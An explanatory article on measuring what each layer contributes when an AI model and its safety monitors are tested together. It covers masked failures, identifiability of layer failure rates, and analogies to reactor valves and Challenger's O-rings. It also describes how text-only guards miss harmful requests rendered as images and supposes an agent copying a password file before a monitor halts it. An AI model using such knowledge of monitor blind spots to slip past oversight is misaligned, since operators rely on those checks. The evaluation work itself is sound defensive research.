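# How to tell what each layer contributes when an AI model and its monitor are tested together

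## What a joint test shows and what it leaves out

Companies that offer AI models to the public rarely rely on the model alone to prevent harm. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters, monitors and sometimes human reviewers that can stop a request before it reaches the model or stop a response before it has any effect. Each component that can prevent harm is a layer, and all the layers, running in their deployed order, form a stack. A joint test sends harmful requests through the whole stack and counts how many end in harm.

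The count is useful, and for some purposes it is enough. But it depends on several components together, so quite different mixtures of good and bad components can produce the same count.

### The route through the layers

When a user asks a chatbot to write malware, the request first reaches an input filter, typically a small classifier that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the filter passes the request, the model either refuses or complies. An output monitor then examines the response and can withhold it. Some operators add a human reviewer. Requests to an agent, meaning a model that runs commands, edits files or sends messages, follow much the same route, except that the monitor has to stop an action before it takes effect.

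A human reviewer who sees only what the monitor flags can confirm or lift a block but cannot catch cases the monitor missed. That reviewer and the monitor therefore count as one layer, which fails if the monitor misses a case or the reviewer wrongly approves one. A reviewer who also checks unflagged cases before they take effect counts as a separate layer.

The safeguards around OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, are an example of this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes model refusals, monitors that run while the model works, and offline detection of abuse. One of the monitors inspects the model's reasoning and actions in real time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before it continues. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the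 task stops. Because the reviewer is the customer, the review can protect against a model that oversteps its instructions but not against a customer with bad intentions. Offline detection works after the fact, so it can block an abuser's later requests but not the one that revealed the abuse.

The order of the layers also affects the results, because each layer receives only what the earlier ones let through, sometimes in altered form. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) assembled seven safeguards around small open models. They put lightweight text checks first, a large classifier later, and at the end the components that change how the model generates its answer. They treat the same seven components in a different order as a different system, whose results can't be inferred from those of the first.

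### Leaks, misses and false alarms

A leak is a test case on which every layer fails, so that the harmful outcome occurs. The model failure rate is the share of test cases on which the model alone would produce that outcome. For the monitor there are two rates, and people often confuse them. The solo miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through when someone measures it by itself on a fixed set of cases. The in-stack miss rate is the share of this particular model's actual failures that it lets through. With a model and one monitor, the leak rate is then

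leak rate = model failure rate × in-stack miss rate.

This equation holds exactly, even if the two layers don't fail independently, because the in-stack miss rate covers only the model's failures. If the solo miss rate is used instead, the equation may not hold.

A false alarm occurs when a layer blocks a harmless case, denying a legitimate user an answer. A leak requires every layer to fail, but a single layer is enough to cause a false alarm. Adding a layer that only blocks therefore can't raise the leak rate or lower the false alarm rate.

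In a small experiment, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, 2026) put an input filter called Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model alone answered 527 of the 720 requests that the benchmarks label harmful, and with the filter it answered 17. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 3 in 250 to 27 in 250, and the filter accounted for 24 of the 27.

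Combining safeguards can block more harmless prompts than their separate results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts through each of seven safeguards separately and found that between 8% and 39% went unanswered, with 8% being the model's refusal rate without any safeguard. At least one safeguard rejected 60% of the prompts when tested separately, but the full stack refused 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 23 additional refusals to two components that alter the model's generation and together cause refusals that neither causes alone. The model was old and weak (Vicuna-7B), so the percentages will not carry over to current products, though the mechanism could.

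### The four cells

With one model and one monitor, every harmful test case falls into one of four cells.

| | Monitor would let it through | Monitor would block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would cause the harm** | *a*: leak | *b*: failure that the monitor catches |
| **Model would hold back** | *c*: the model alone prevents harm | *d*: either layer would prevent harm |

A joint test of *N* cases gives *a*, and so the sum of the other three cells, but not their individual values. The model failure rate, (*a* + *b*)/*N*, and the in-stack miss rate, *a*/(*a* + *b*), both require *b*. For a filter that judges the request, the solo miss rate on the same cases is (*a* + *c*)/*N*, which requires *c*. The solo miss rate of a monitor that judges responses is measured on a fixed collection of harmful responses, which may well have come from a different model.

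A reader can fill in all four cells for the experiment with Jev, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored the unfiltered model's response to every request as well as the filter's score. The counts are 17 for *a*, 510 for *b*, 5 for *c* and 188 for *d*. The joint result is 17 in 720, or 2.4%. The model answered 73% of the harmful requests, and the filter missed 3.2% of those. A reader who knew only the 2.4% might reasonably have assumed that the model refused many more requests than it did. The filter's solo miss rate on the same requests, 22 in 720, is almost identical to the 3.2%, but this need not hold for other pairings, since a monitor's misses depend on which failures the model produces.

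These counts treat a request as "answered" if the response matched nothing on a list of refusal phrases. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests, 34 were harmful, so the counts somewhat overstate harm. In the cases counted in *d*, the model refuses a harmful request that the monitor would also have flagged. Under the definition above, these flags are not false alarms, because the requests were harmful. An operator whose staff must read every flag may disagree, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts refused harm as benign. By that standard, a monitor that judged the intent of the tasks so far did badly. With each of nine models as the monitor, it flagged at least 82% of the traces in which the assistant had refused. The refusals explained that the tasks looked like fraud, which the monitor took as confirmation. Anyone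 comparing published false-alarm rates needs to know whether each rate counts these cases as false alarms.

### Three systems with one score

Now suppose that three companies each run a joint test with 1,000 harmful requests and each record 20 leaks, a rate of 2%.

A joint test can give the same result for three very different systems. In system A, the model fails on 200 requests and the monitor misses 10% of those failures. In system B, the model fails on only 20 requests, but the monitor catches none of the failures. In system C, the model complies with all 1,000 requests it receives, but the monitor misses only 2% of them. In each system, 20 failures get past the monitor.

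Suppose users then discover a new way of phrasing requests that raises the model failure rate in A and B to 50%, while each monitor still misses the same share of failures. A now leaks 5% and B leaks 50%. C stays at 2% because its model already failed every time.

C looks like the safest design here only because the change affected a layer that C didn't rely on. If attackers find a way around the monitor instead, the ranking reverses.

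| System | Model failures per 1,000 | In-stack miss rate | Leaks in the joint test | Leaks if the model fails on half the requests or more | Leaks if the monitor stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10% | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 20 | 100% | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| C | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented and deliberately extreme, but measurements have shown something close to the contrast between B and C. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) rendered harmful requests as pictures of text and sent them to a model that accepts images, with one of several guards (filters that block a prompt before the model answers) in front of it. The system refused all 100 requests with one guard in place and 91 with another. Those scores make the guards look similar, but the first guard, which can read images, had blocked 99 of the requests itself. The second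 reads only text and had blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. Because the pictures never reached the text-only guard, its failure to block them was not poor performance in the usual sense.

### Who needs the split

A developer with a 2% leak rate and a limited budget has to decide what to repair. The leak rate is the model's failure rate times the monitor's miss rate, so halving either one halves it, and it is sensible to choose whichever is cheaper to halve. In system B, replacing the useless monitor with one as good as A's would cut leaks from 20 per 1,000 to 2. In system C, the obvious repair is to the model, and reducing its failures to A's level while keeping the same monitor would cut leaks to 4 per 1,000. The joint test doesn't show the developer which of these repairs to choose.

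A good monitor also makes it hard to judge a model update, because few of the model's failures get past it. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests (prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counts as a failure and a monitor behind both models misses 1% of failures, a figure chosen purely for illustration, then 1,000 requests would produce about four missed failures with the old model and about one with the new. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the joint test might well miss a nearly fivefold drop in the model's failures. It could equally miss a rise, in which case the monitor would mask the model's failures.

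This is a good reason to test the model on its own, as OpenAI does. The system card's jailbreak section covers the model without the production safeguards, and OpenAI states that this section "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". The card also reports the model's refusal scores on biological requests separately from its discussion of the monitor's performance. The evaluator can use such scores to answer the question about the update, but can't tell from them how many of the remaining failures the monitor would catch.

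The need for separate results is clearest when someone moves a monitor from one system to another. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the text-only guards could appear effective when the model behind them was cautious enough to refuse the requests itself. They made almost no difference in front of Pixtral-12B, which tends to comply with the same requests. Attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, and 59% and 61% of the time with the two text-only guards. The guard that reads images reduced the rate to 2%. A buyer who had seen only joint results from the more cautious model would have had little warning that the text-only guards would fail with Pixtral-12B.

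### The case for the single figure

One can object that what each layer contributes matters only to the developer, because harm reaches the public only through leaks. Someone whose bank account an AI agent has emptied gains nothing from learning that the monitor was sound and the model was at fault. A regulator who wants to limit such events should arguably set a limit on leaks and let companies decide how to meet it. On this view, a stack with one excellent layer and one useless layer is no worse than any other stack with a 2% leak rate.

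Zhang and colleagues concede that a system may be safe even if its guard contributes nothing, because the model alone can keep it safe. A joint test also captures interactions between layers, which separate tests miss. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the dominant classifier from their stack and attacked the remaining six layers together, 57% of the harmful behaviours got through, compared with the 47% they had estimated from attacks on each layer separately. A regulator who relied on the separate results would have been too optimistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accept attacks on all safeguards combined, as well as attacks on individual components, as evidence that safeguards suffice.

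So the joint leak rate is the right measure of how much harm gets through this stack, in this configuration, on inputs like those in the test. The objection is wrong only if it treats the figure as a forecast. Its defenders can reply that the remedy is to repeat the joint test whenever something changes, and the Institute does recommend regular reassessment. That works for changes the developer makes, such as a new model, because the developer can run the test before release. But attackers don't warn the company that runs system B before they change their requests, so it would learn of the jump from 2% to 50% only once the new requests were arriving. A record showing that its monitor had caught nothing would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

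## Masked failures: how a working layer hides a broken one

A monitor can stop working without changing the result of a joint test. If the model refuses every harmful request in the test, the monitor has nothing to catch, and the test records no leaks whether or not the monitor works. A masked failure is a failure of one layer that doesn't appear in the test result because another layer stopped the case. It does no harm during the test, but the broken layer won't provide protection the next time the other layer fails, and an operator who reads the result has no reason to repair it.

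A latent fault is a defect that nothing has triggered yet. Suppose a monitor can't read text in a certain encoding. The fault is latent until such text arrives. Once a harmful response in that encoding gets past the monitor, the monitor has failed. If a human reviewer then stops the response, the failure is masked.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several layers together, such as an outage at the data centre that runs both the input filter and the monitor. Mitra and McCluskey, who simulated error-detection schemes for logic circuits, point out that redundant systems are vulnerable to these failures. A joint test is fairly good at finding one that is present during the test, because no layer remains to stop the harmful cases and the leak count jumps. It is much worse at finding the loss of a single layer.

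### Which layer hides which

Suppose the model writes malware on request and the output monitor withholds the response. The joint test counts this as a success, and its result doesn't show the model's error. A later layer can hide an input filter's failure in the same way, as the cautious model did for the text-only guard in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In these cases the evidence at least exists for a while, and the operator can find the model's error later if someone has kept the response.

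An earlier layer can also keep a later one from being tested at all. The input filter in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment let only 22 harmful requests through, so a model that answered all of them would have raised the joint result only from 17 leaks to 22. Strictly speaking, the model's weakness is latent on the blocked requests, because the model never receives them. The test result is still just as uninformative, and there are no responses to check afterwards, so someone has to run the model on the blocked requests separately.

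### Undetectable faults in redundant circuits

Engineers who test digital circuits have dealt with this problem since at least the 1960s. The textbook *Logic Design for Array-Based Circuits* defines a fault as masked if it can't be observed at any of the circuit's outputs. One cause is redundancy.

*Basic test concepts*, a tutorial on circuit testing, gives an example with three inputs, A, B and C. The output is on if A is on and C is off, if B and C are both on, or if A and B are both on. The last condition is superfluous, because when A and B are both on, the first condition is met if C is off and the second is met if C is on. If the part of the circuit that computes the last condition gets stuck at "off", the output is still correct for all eight combinations of inputs, so no test of the settled output alone will find the fault.

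*Fault Detection in Redundant Circuits* (Friedman, 1967) showed that an undetectable fault can also invalidate a set of tests for later faults if the tests assume that only one fault occurs at a time.

A smaller, invented circuit shows how this can happen. Its output is on if A is on, or if B is on while A is off. The condition "while A is off" makes no difference, because the output is on anyway when A is on. Suppose a fault makes the second part respond to B alone. The output is still correct for every input. Later, the wire that carries A to the first part breaks, and a tester switches on both A and B. Without the earlier fault, the output would now be off, which would expose the broken wire. With that fault, B turns the output on and the circuit passes. Switching on A alone would still expose the break, but the tester had good reason to think the test with both on was enough.

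Friedman took this as another reason to remove some kinds of redundancy from circuits. He made an exception for redundancy that serves a purpose, such as preventing a brief wrong output while an input switches. Testing for one fault at a time may still be valid with that kind of redundancy. The redundant condition in the three-input circuit is of this harmless kind.

Few developers would remove a monitor to make their tests easier to read. AI layers also differ from an unnecessary piece of logic because each misses some cases that another would catch. Losing a layer usually raises the leak rate, and a large enough joint test can detect the increase. The size needed depends on how often the surviving layer fails. If the model fails on 1% of harmful requests and the monitor isn't working, a test with 100 requests still has a 37% chance of recording no leaks.

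### Two check valves in series

Nuclear engineers met the same problem with check valves, which let water flow in one direction and close if the flow starts to reverse. In many pressurized water reactors, the lines that deliver emergency cooling water connect the high-pressure reactor to low-pressure piping outside the containment building. Two check valves in series keep the reactor's water out of that piping. If both fail, the low-pressure piping can burst, and the reactor loses coolant outside the building designed to contain an accident.

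The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 called this sequence Event V and found that it contributed significantly to the risk from core melt. One valve can be stuck open for years while the other holds. Pumping water through the line shows that both valves open, but not that either closes again.

Rubin, in *The Probability of Intersystem LOCA* (1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worked out how much this matters. (A LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident.) If two valves fail at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂ per year and nobody tests them, the probability that valve 1 fails and valve 2 fails after it, all within *t* years, is approximately

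λ₁ × λ₂ × *t*² / 2.

Because the time is squared, doubling the time without a test quadruples the probability. Rubin estimated that a valve fails to close properly after use 2.6 times per 1,000 valve-years and that its disk ruptures 8.8 times per 100,000 valve-years. He left out the case where both valves fail to close, because the operators would notice it at start-up, when reactor water would escape through relief valves on the low-pressure side.

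For one pair of valves, the average accident rate came to 9.5 per million reactor-years if nobody tested them over the plant's 40-year life, and 0.24 per million if they were leak-tested every year. The rate falls by a factor of 40 because the average risk is proportional to the interval between tests. Rubin warned that the failure rates were uncertain, so the ratio is more reliable than either figure.

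Some plants had a third valve in the line, driven by a motor and normally closed. Rubin estimated that it raised the risk to 280 per million reactor-years, about 30 times the figure for the two check valves alone. With the third valve closed, nobody would notice if a plant started up with both check valves leaking. The testing code required operators to open the motor-operated valve every 90 days to confirm that it worked, which then let reactor pressure into the weak piping. Yearly leak tests of the check valves brought the risk down only to 6.8 per million. Rubin proposed leaving the extra valve open while the plant was under pressure, so that a double leak would show. At the Sequoyah plant, six lines with a closed third valve accounted for about 1.7 of the estimated 1.8 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

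A layer that only blocks still can't raise the leak rate on a fixed set of cases if the condition of every layer is also fixed. But here the operators regularly opened the added valve, which had let the other two deteriorate unnoticed. A company runs the same risk if it puts a new monitor behind its model, the model's refusals deteriorate, and it then switches the monitor off for an hour's maintenance.

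In response, the regulator insisted on evidence about each valve. NRC's *LWR Primary Coolant System Pressure Isolation Valves* (1980), a letter to the operators of all light-water reactors, noted that the Reactor Safety Study had averaged the risk over only five years and so missed its growth over a plant's life. Operators could either continuously monitor the pressure on the low-pressure side of each check valve, or inspect each valve with a leak test, ultrasound or X-rays at every shutdown and whenever either check valve had moved from its closed position.

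In April 1981 the NRC ordered 34 older plants to leak-test specified valves individually. Other older plants still had no such requirement. In *Periodic Verification of Leak Tight Integrity of Pressure Isolation Valves* (1987), the NRC asked every operator what it did to verify each valve "as an independent barrier".

Testing a valve separately helps only if the test covers the right function. NRC's *Issue 105 Interfacing Systems LOCA LWRs* reports that, for most boiling water reactors, showing that the check valves could move was once considered sufficient proof that they would hold pressure. From 1980, the standard specifications for these reactors required leak tests at least every 18 months and after any work on a valve. A valve can move freely even when parts inside it are broken. NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-85* (1988) describes an incident that year at the Diablo Canyon plant,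 where workers had moved a check valve by hand several times without trouble before a mechanic noticed that two of the studs inside it had broken completely.

### The putty in the booster joint

The Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had joints with two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary didn't seal. Putty on the side facing the burning fuel protected the rings from heat. Before a flight, technicians checked for leaks by pumping air through a small port into the space between the rings and watching for a drop in pressure.

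The putty could defeat this check. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that at 100 pounds per square inch "the putty could mask a primary O-ring that was not sealing". The putty blocked air that got past the primary ring, so the pressure held as if the ring were sound.

This appears to have happened on STS 51-B, a flight launched on April 29, 1985, after its nozzle joints were checked at 100 psi. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, took one of those joints apart on June 25, after another shuttle had already flown. Its engineers found that hot gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches. The predicted maximum for a ring that seals was 0.090 inches, and Mulloy concluded that this one had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. So the bad ring had been hidden by the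 putty on the ground and then by the secondary ring in flight.

NASA responded by checking the nozzle joints at 200 psi, a pressure it already used on the field joints between the booster's segments. According to Mulloy, test data indicated that air at 200 psi would always blow through the putty, so a primary ring that didn't seal could no longer pass the check. But the air also left holes in the putty, through which a jet of hot gas could reach the primary ring during launch. The Commission reported higher rates of O-ring damage at higher check pressures.

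| Joint | Leak-check pressure | Flights with O-ring anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 or 100 psi | 1 of the first 9 flights |
| Field | 200 psi | "over half" |
| Nozzle | 50 psi | 12% |
| Nozzle | 100 psi | 56% |
| Nozzle | 200 psi | 88% |

The figure of "over half" looks too high. The Commission's own flight-by-flight list shows field-joint damage on six of the fifteen flights between the change to 200 psi and the Challenger launch, or 40%, which is still far above one in nine. Each nozzle percentage also rests on only eight or nine flights, and NASA had switched to a different putty in the summer of 1983, shortly before it began raising the pressures. Still, a Thiokol engineer who reviewed the damage in April 1984 blamed the higher pressure rather than the putty, and Mulloy agreed in testimony that the leak check was one cause of the holes. Both organizations knew of the side effect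 but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the joint had really passed.

The secondary ring in the field joints had the opposite problem, because no gas reached it whenever the primary ring sealed. A long run of successful flights therefore gave no evidence that the backup worked. From 1977 on, ground pressure tests indicated that the joint opened slightly under load, and by 1982 NASA's managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the secondary ring could stop working once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. That December, NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant. Yet a flight review in February 1985 accepted damage to the rings partly because of "redundancy". Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he knew of no experience showing that the backup existed.

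NASA's rules had required engineers to design redundant systems in a way that let them verify between flights that the systems worked. NASA waived the redundancy requirement for this joint in March 1983. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well the O-ring material followed a widening gap. At 100°F it kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

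Challenger launched in January 1986 with a joint temperature of 31°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident attributed its loss to the failure of a field joint in the right booster. The leak-check pressure for that flight was 200 psi, so putty probably had not hidden a bad ring during the check. The lack of evidence about the secondary ring is more relevant. NASA's managers had kept treating that ring as a backup, although they could not confirm from flights that it was one.

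### How fast dead layers accumulate

The growth of hidden failures is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a stack has two layers, either of which is enough to stop every harmful case in the joint test. Each breaks at a rate of 0.1 a year, independently of the other, and nobody repairs anything. The probability that a given layer still works after ten years is e^(−0.1 × 10), or about 0.368. Then

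- both layers work in 0.368² = 13.5% of stacks;
- exactly one works in 2 × 0.368 × 0.632 = 46.5%;
- neither works in 0.632² = 40.0%.

The joint test passes every stack in which at least one layer works, which is 60% of them. Of the stacks that pass, about 77% (46.5 out of 60) have a dead layer, up from 17% after one year and 56% after five. Passing the same test therefore becomes weaker evidence over time that both layers work.

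Now suppose that someone tests each layer separately once a year and repairs it at once if it has failed. Engineers call this a proof test, and they measure its benefit by average unavailability, meaning the share of time for which a component is out of action. A layer with failure rate λ has a probability of roughly λ*t* of being dead at time *t* after its last test. Averaged over a test interval *T*, this gives

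average unavailability of one layer ≈ λ*T*/2.

With λ = 0.1 and *T* = 1 the result is 5%. For two independent layers tested on the same day, the probability that both are dead at time *t* is roughly (λ*t*)², and the average is

average unavailability of both layers ≈ (λ*T*)²/3,

or about 0.3%. Multiplying the two averages of 5% would give 0.25%, which is too low, because both layers are most likely to be dead at the same moment, just before the next test. Testing them half a year apart reduces the average to 5(λ*T*)²/24, or about 0.2%.

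Comparing yearly separate tests with no tests is a little unfair to the joint test. A fairer comparison is with an operator who also tests every year, but only jointly, and repairs both layers whenever the stack fails.

| Regime | Time with exactly one layer dead | Time with both layers dead |
|---|---|---|
| No tests or repairs, average over the first ten years | 40% | 17% |
| Yearly joint test, repair of both layers when it fails (long-run average) | 65% | 3.2% |
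| Yearly separate tests, repair of any dead layer | 9% | 0.3% |

Yearly joint testing is far better than no testing, because it limits how long both layers can be broken at once. But it leaves the stack with only one working layer most of the time, and both layers are broken at once about ten times as often as with separate yearly tests.

These calculations assume that each test finds every failure and damages nothing, which was not true of the leak check on the booster joint. They also assume that the two layers fail independently. If one failure in twenty disabled both layers together, both would be broken nearly 0.6% of the time under yearly separate testing, instead of about 0.3%. A joint test would find these shared failures just as quickly as separate tests would.

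### Whether software can break

One could object that all this applies only to hardware, and that a failure rate of 0.1 a year is meaningless for an AI safeguard. Rubber burns and valves stick, but a classifier that nobody changes should give the same answers in its tenth year as in its first.

In Rubin's figures, the valves' main problem was not wear but failure to close properly after use, which is why he recommended leak tests whenever water had flowed through them. Software layers also break after particular events. A developer retrains a model to be more helpful, and it begins to comply with requests it used to refuse. An operator raises a filter's threshold after complaints about false alarms and forgets to lower it again. The monitor's server goes down, and the stack, configured to keep serving customers, lets everything through unchecked. Suppliers can also replace a model without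 telling anyone, and one group measuring safeguards in 2026 received model versions it hadn't requested.

The operator may not hear of such a failure from users either. Legitimate users will complain within minutes if a filter starts blocking everything, but if it stops blocking anything, they will notice nothing or perhaps find the product slightly better. Ordinary traffic shows that legitimate requests get through, but it is little evidence of whether the filter would block harmful ones.

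The objection is right that software doesn't fail at a constant rate. Failures cluster around changes, so a calendar alone is a poor guide to when to test. The NRC's rule that the check valves be tested at every shutdown and after every movement carries over quite well to AI systems, where each layer would be tested after every update or change of settings. An operator still needs regular tests in between, because its own list of updates doesn't include outages or suppliers' unannounced changes.

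Software has a large advantage here, because sending a monitor a few known harmful requests costs almost nothing and doesn't damage it, so an operator can do it every day. At the failure rate used above, testing daily instead of yearly would cut a layer's average downtime from about 18 days a year to little more than an hour. That applies only to a monitor that has stopped working altogether, since one that still catches the familiar requests but misses a new type of attack would pass every test.

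## What can be worked out from which records

An operator can test its layers separately as often as it likes, but an auditor or customer may have only the log of a joint test. What they can learn from it depends on what the operator recorded for each case.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Otherwise, different values would produce exactly the same data, so a bigger test doesn't help. The separate layers' failure rates are identifiable from some logs but not others.

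The table compares four kinds of log for a model followed by one output monitor. The letters stand for the four cells defined earlier: *a* for leaks, *b* for failures that the monitor catches, *c* for cases where only the model would prevent harm, and *d* for cases where either layer would. The last column refers to the three systems that each leaked on 20 of 1,000 requests: A (a fairly good model and monitor), B (a good model and a useless monitor) and C (a model that always complies and a very good monitor).

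| What the log shows for each case | Counts it gives | Can an evaluator tell A, B and C apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether harm got through | *a*, and *b* + *c* + *d* together | No |
| The same, plus the layer that stopped the case | *a*, *b*, and *c* + *d* together | Yes in this arrangement, but not always in others |
| Every layer's verdict | *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* | Yes |
| Every layer's verdict, with uncertain labels of harm | All four, with errors | Usually, though the monitor's miss rate may be badly wrong |

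### Outcome only

A log that records only whether harm got through gives the leak rate and nothing else. A leak rate of 2% is consistent with any model failure rate from 2% to 100%, and systems A, B and C have three different rates in that range. Testing a million requests would measure the leak rate more precisely but would not narrow the range.

One more measurement, the model's failure rate when run alone on the same requests, is enough to identify the system. If that rate is 20%, the in-stack miss rate must be 2% divided by 20%, or 10%, and the system is A.

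### Bounds from solo rates

It is tempting to go the other way and predict the leak rate from separate tests. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of the cases and the monitor would let through a share *q* of the same cases. A leak requires both to fail, so the leak rate can't exceed the smaller of the two. If *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable. Therefore

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ leak rate ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

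If both rates are 10%, the leak rate may lie anywhere from 0 to 10%. Multiplying them gives 1%, which is right if the layers fail independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe the possibilities as a spectrum, from two software channels that never fail on the same input to two that always do. Independence is a single point somewhere in the middle. (The "pfd" of the title is the probability of failure on demand, the share of occasions on which a safety system fails to act when it should.)

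A third layer that fails on 10% of cases doesn't narrow the range, because all three may fail on the same cases. The bounds are narrow only if some layer almost never fails, or if all but one almost always fail. In system C the model always fails, so the leak rate must equal *q*. In the experiment with the filter Jev, the model answered 527 of the 720 harmful requests and the filter missed 22, so the number of leaks had to be between 0 and 22, and it was 17.

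Both rates must come from the same cases. The monitor's solo miss rate on another model's responses isn't *q*, and the true leak rate may fall outside bounds calculated from it.

### The layer that stopped the case

A more useful log also shows which layer stopped each case. With an output monitor that reads the model's complete response, this log is enough to tell the three systems apart. A's log would show 800 refusals by the model, 180 blocks by the monitor and 20 leaks. B's would show 980 refusals and no blocks, and C's would show no refusals and 980 blocks. The number of blocks is *b*, so the evaluator can calculate the model failure rate and the in-stack miss rate. The log doesn't show what the monitor would have done with the refused requests, which matters if the operator wants to put the same monitor behind a less cautious model.

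The result is different if the other layer is an input filter. The filter acts before the model, so its blocks can include requests that the model would have refused as well as those it would have answered. Suppose the filter in each of the three systems blocks every request that the model would have refused. All three logs would then show 980 blocks by the filter, no refusals and 20 leaks. B's filter would look excellent, although it misses every request that the model would answer. This is an extreme case, but an evaluator who has only the log can't rule it out.

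Sometimes a log records that a case was stopped but not which layer stopped it, perhaps because the model's refusals and the monitor's blocks produce the same message. Engineers who run life tests on machines have a similar problem with series systems, which fail as soon as one component fails. They can often narrow the cause only to a few components, and they call such a cause masked. Their methods carry over because a stack likewise stops a case when at least one layer stops it.

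According to *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (2017), much of the work on this problem assumes that a cause is equally likely to go unidentified whichever component was responsible. An AI log could easily break that assumption. Suppose system A's log loses the source of half the monitor's blocks but none of the model's refusals. The log then shows 800 refusals, 90 blocks by the monitor and 90 cases of unknown origin. An analyst who divides the unknown cases in the same proportion as the known ones would credit the monitor with 99 blocks instead of 180. The calculated model failure rate would be 12% instead of 20%, and the in-stack miss rate 17% instead of 10%.

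A better remedy is to investigate a random sample of the unlabelled cases closely, as *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* does. The sample needn't be large. If an evaluator traced 100 of the 980 stopped cases in each system, they would find that the monitor had stopped about 18 in A, none in B and all 100 in C.

### Runs that the monitor halts

*Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of statistical methods for survival data, distinguishes a missing cause label from dependence between the causes. An evaluator can often recover a missing label by investigating. Dependence is harder to deal with, and it arises whenever a monitor halts an agent partway through a task.

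Suppose an agent has copied a file of passwords and the monitor halts the run. The agent might have gone on to send the file to an outsider, or it might have deleted the copy and reported its mistake. Statisticians call the outcome censored, because the monitor stopped the run before anyone could see what the agent would do.

Suppose a log records 1,000 runs, of which 20 end in harm, 180 are halted by the monitor and 800 finish harmlessly. Both system A and system B could produce this log. If all of the halted runs were heading for harm, the model failure rate is 20% and the monitor misses 10% of failures, as in system A. If none of them were, the model failure rate is 2% and the monitor has caught no failures, as in system B.

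Leaving out the halted runs and dividing 20 by the remaining 820 gives a model failure rate of 2.4%. This calculation is reasonable only if the halted runs were no more dangerous than the others, and a good monitor violates that assumption by halting the more dangerous runs.

Medical statisticians know this as the problem of competing risks. When an animal dies of one disease, we can't observe when another disease would have killed it. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that records of the time and cause of each death don't determine how long the animals would have lived under each risk alone, unless we assume something about how the risks are related. The usual assumption is that they are independent. Tsiatis showed that a model with independent risks can fit any set of such records perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the risks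 are independent.

The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the probability that an animal would survive the first risk to age *t*₁ and the second to age *t*₂ is

exp(−λ*t*₁ − μ*t*₂ − δ*t*₁*t*₂),

where δ is zero if the risks are independent. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, about 37% of the animals would reach age 10 if they faced only the first risk. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%. Here the assumption makes the first risk look worse than it is. For an agent and its monitor, the error would normally go the other way, because the monitor tends to halt the runs that are heading for harm, and so the model looks safer than it is.

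The same difficulty occurs in engineering. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004), in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks*, note that the time of each failure and the identity of the failed component aren't enough to estimate how long each component would last, without assumptions that nobody can test. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that additional information about each case, such as a patient's age, can make the separate risks identifiable, but only if it affects the risks in a particular mathematical form. An evaluator of agents would have to justify a similar assumption about how, say, the type of task affects both the model's behaviour and the monitor's.

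Courts and banks face a simpler version of the problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so it can check its predictions only on the people it accepted. Doctors treating patients after cardiac arrest have the same difficulty, because their treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for two groups of patients separately, using standard accuracy measures for those whose outcome was certain and experts' estimates of what would have happened for the rest.

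An operator could ask security staff to read the halted runs and judge which would have caused harm. These judgements are still guesses, so the operator should report them separately from observed harm. Continuing the halted runs in a simulated environment gives stronger evidence.

### How a good model starves the monitor's test

The third kind of log records what every layer would do with every case, including cases that another layer has already stopped. The evaluator then knows all four cells and can calculate every rate without assuming independence. Systems A, B and C are easy to tell apart, whatever the order of their layers. The only remaining error is sampling error, which can be very large for a monitor behind a good model.

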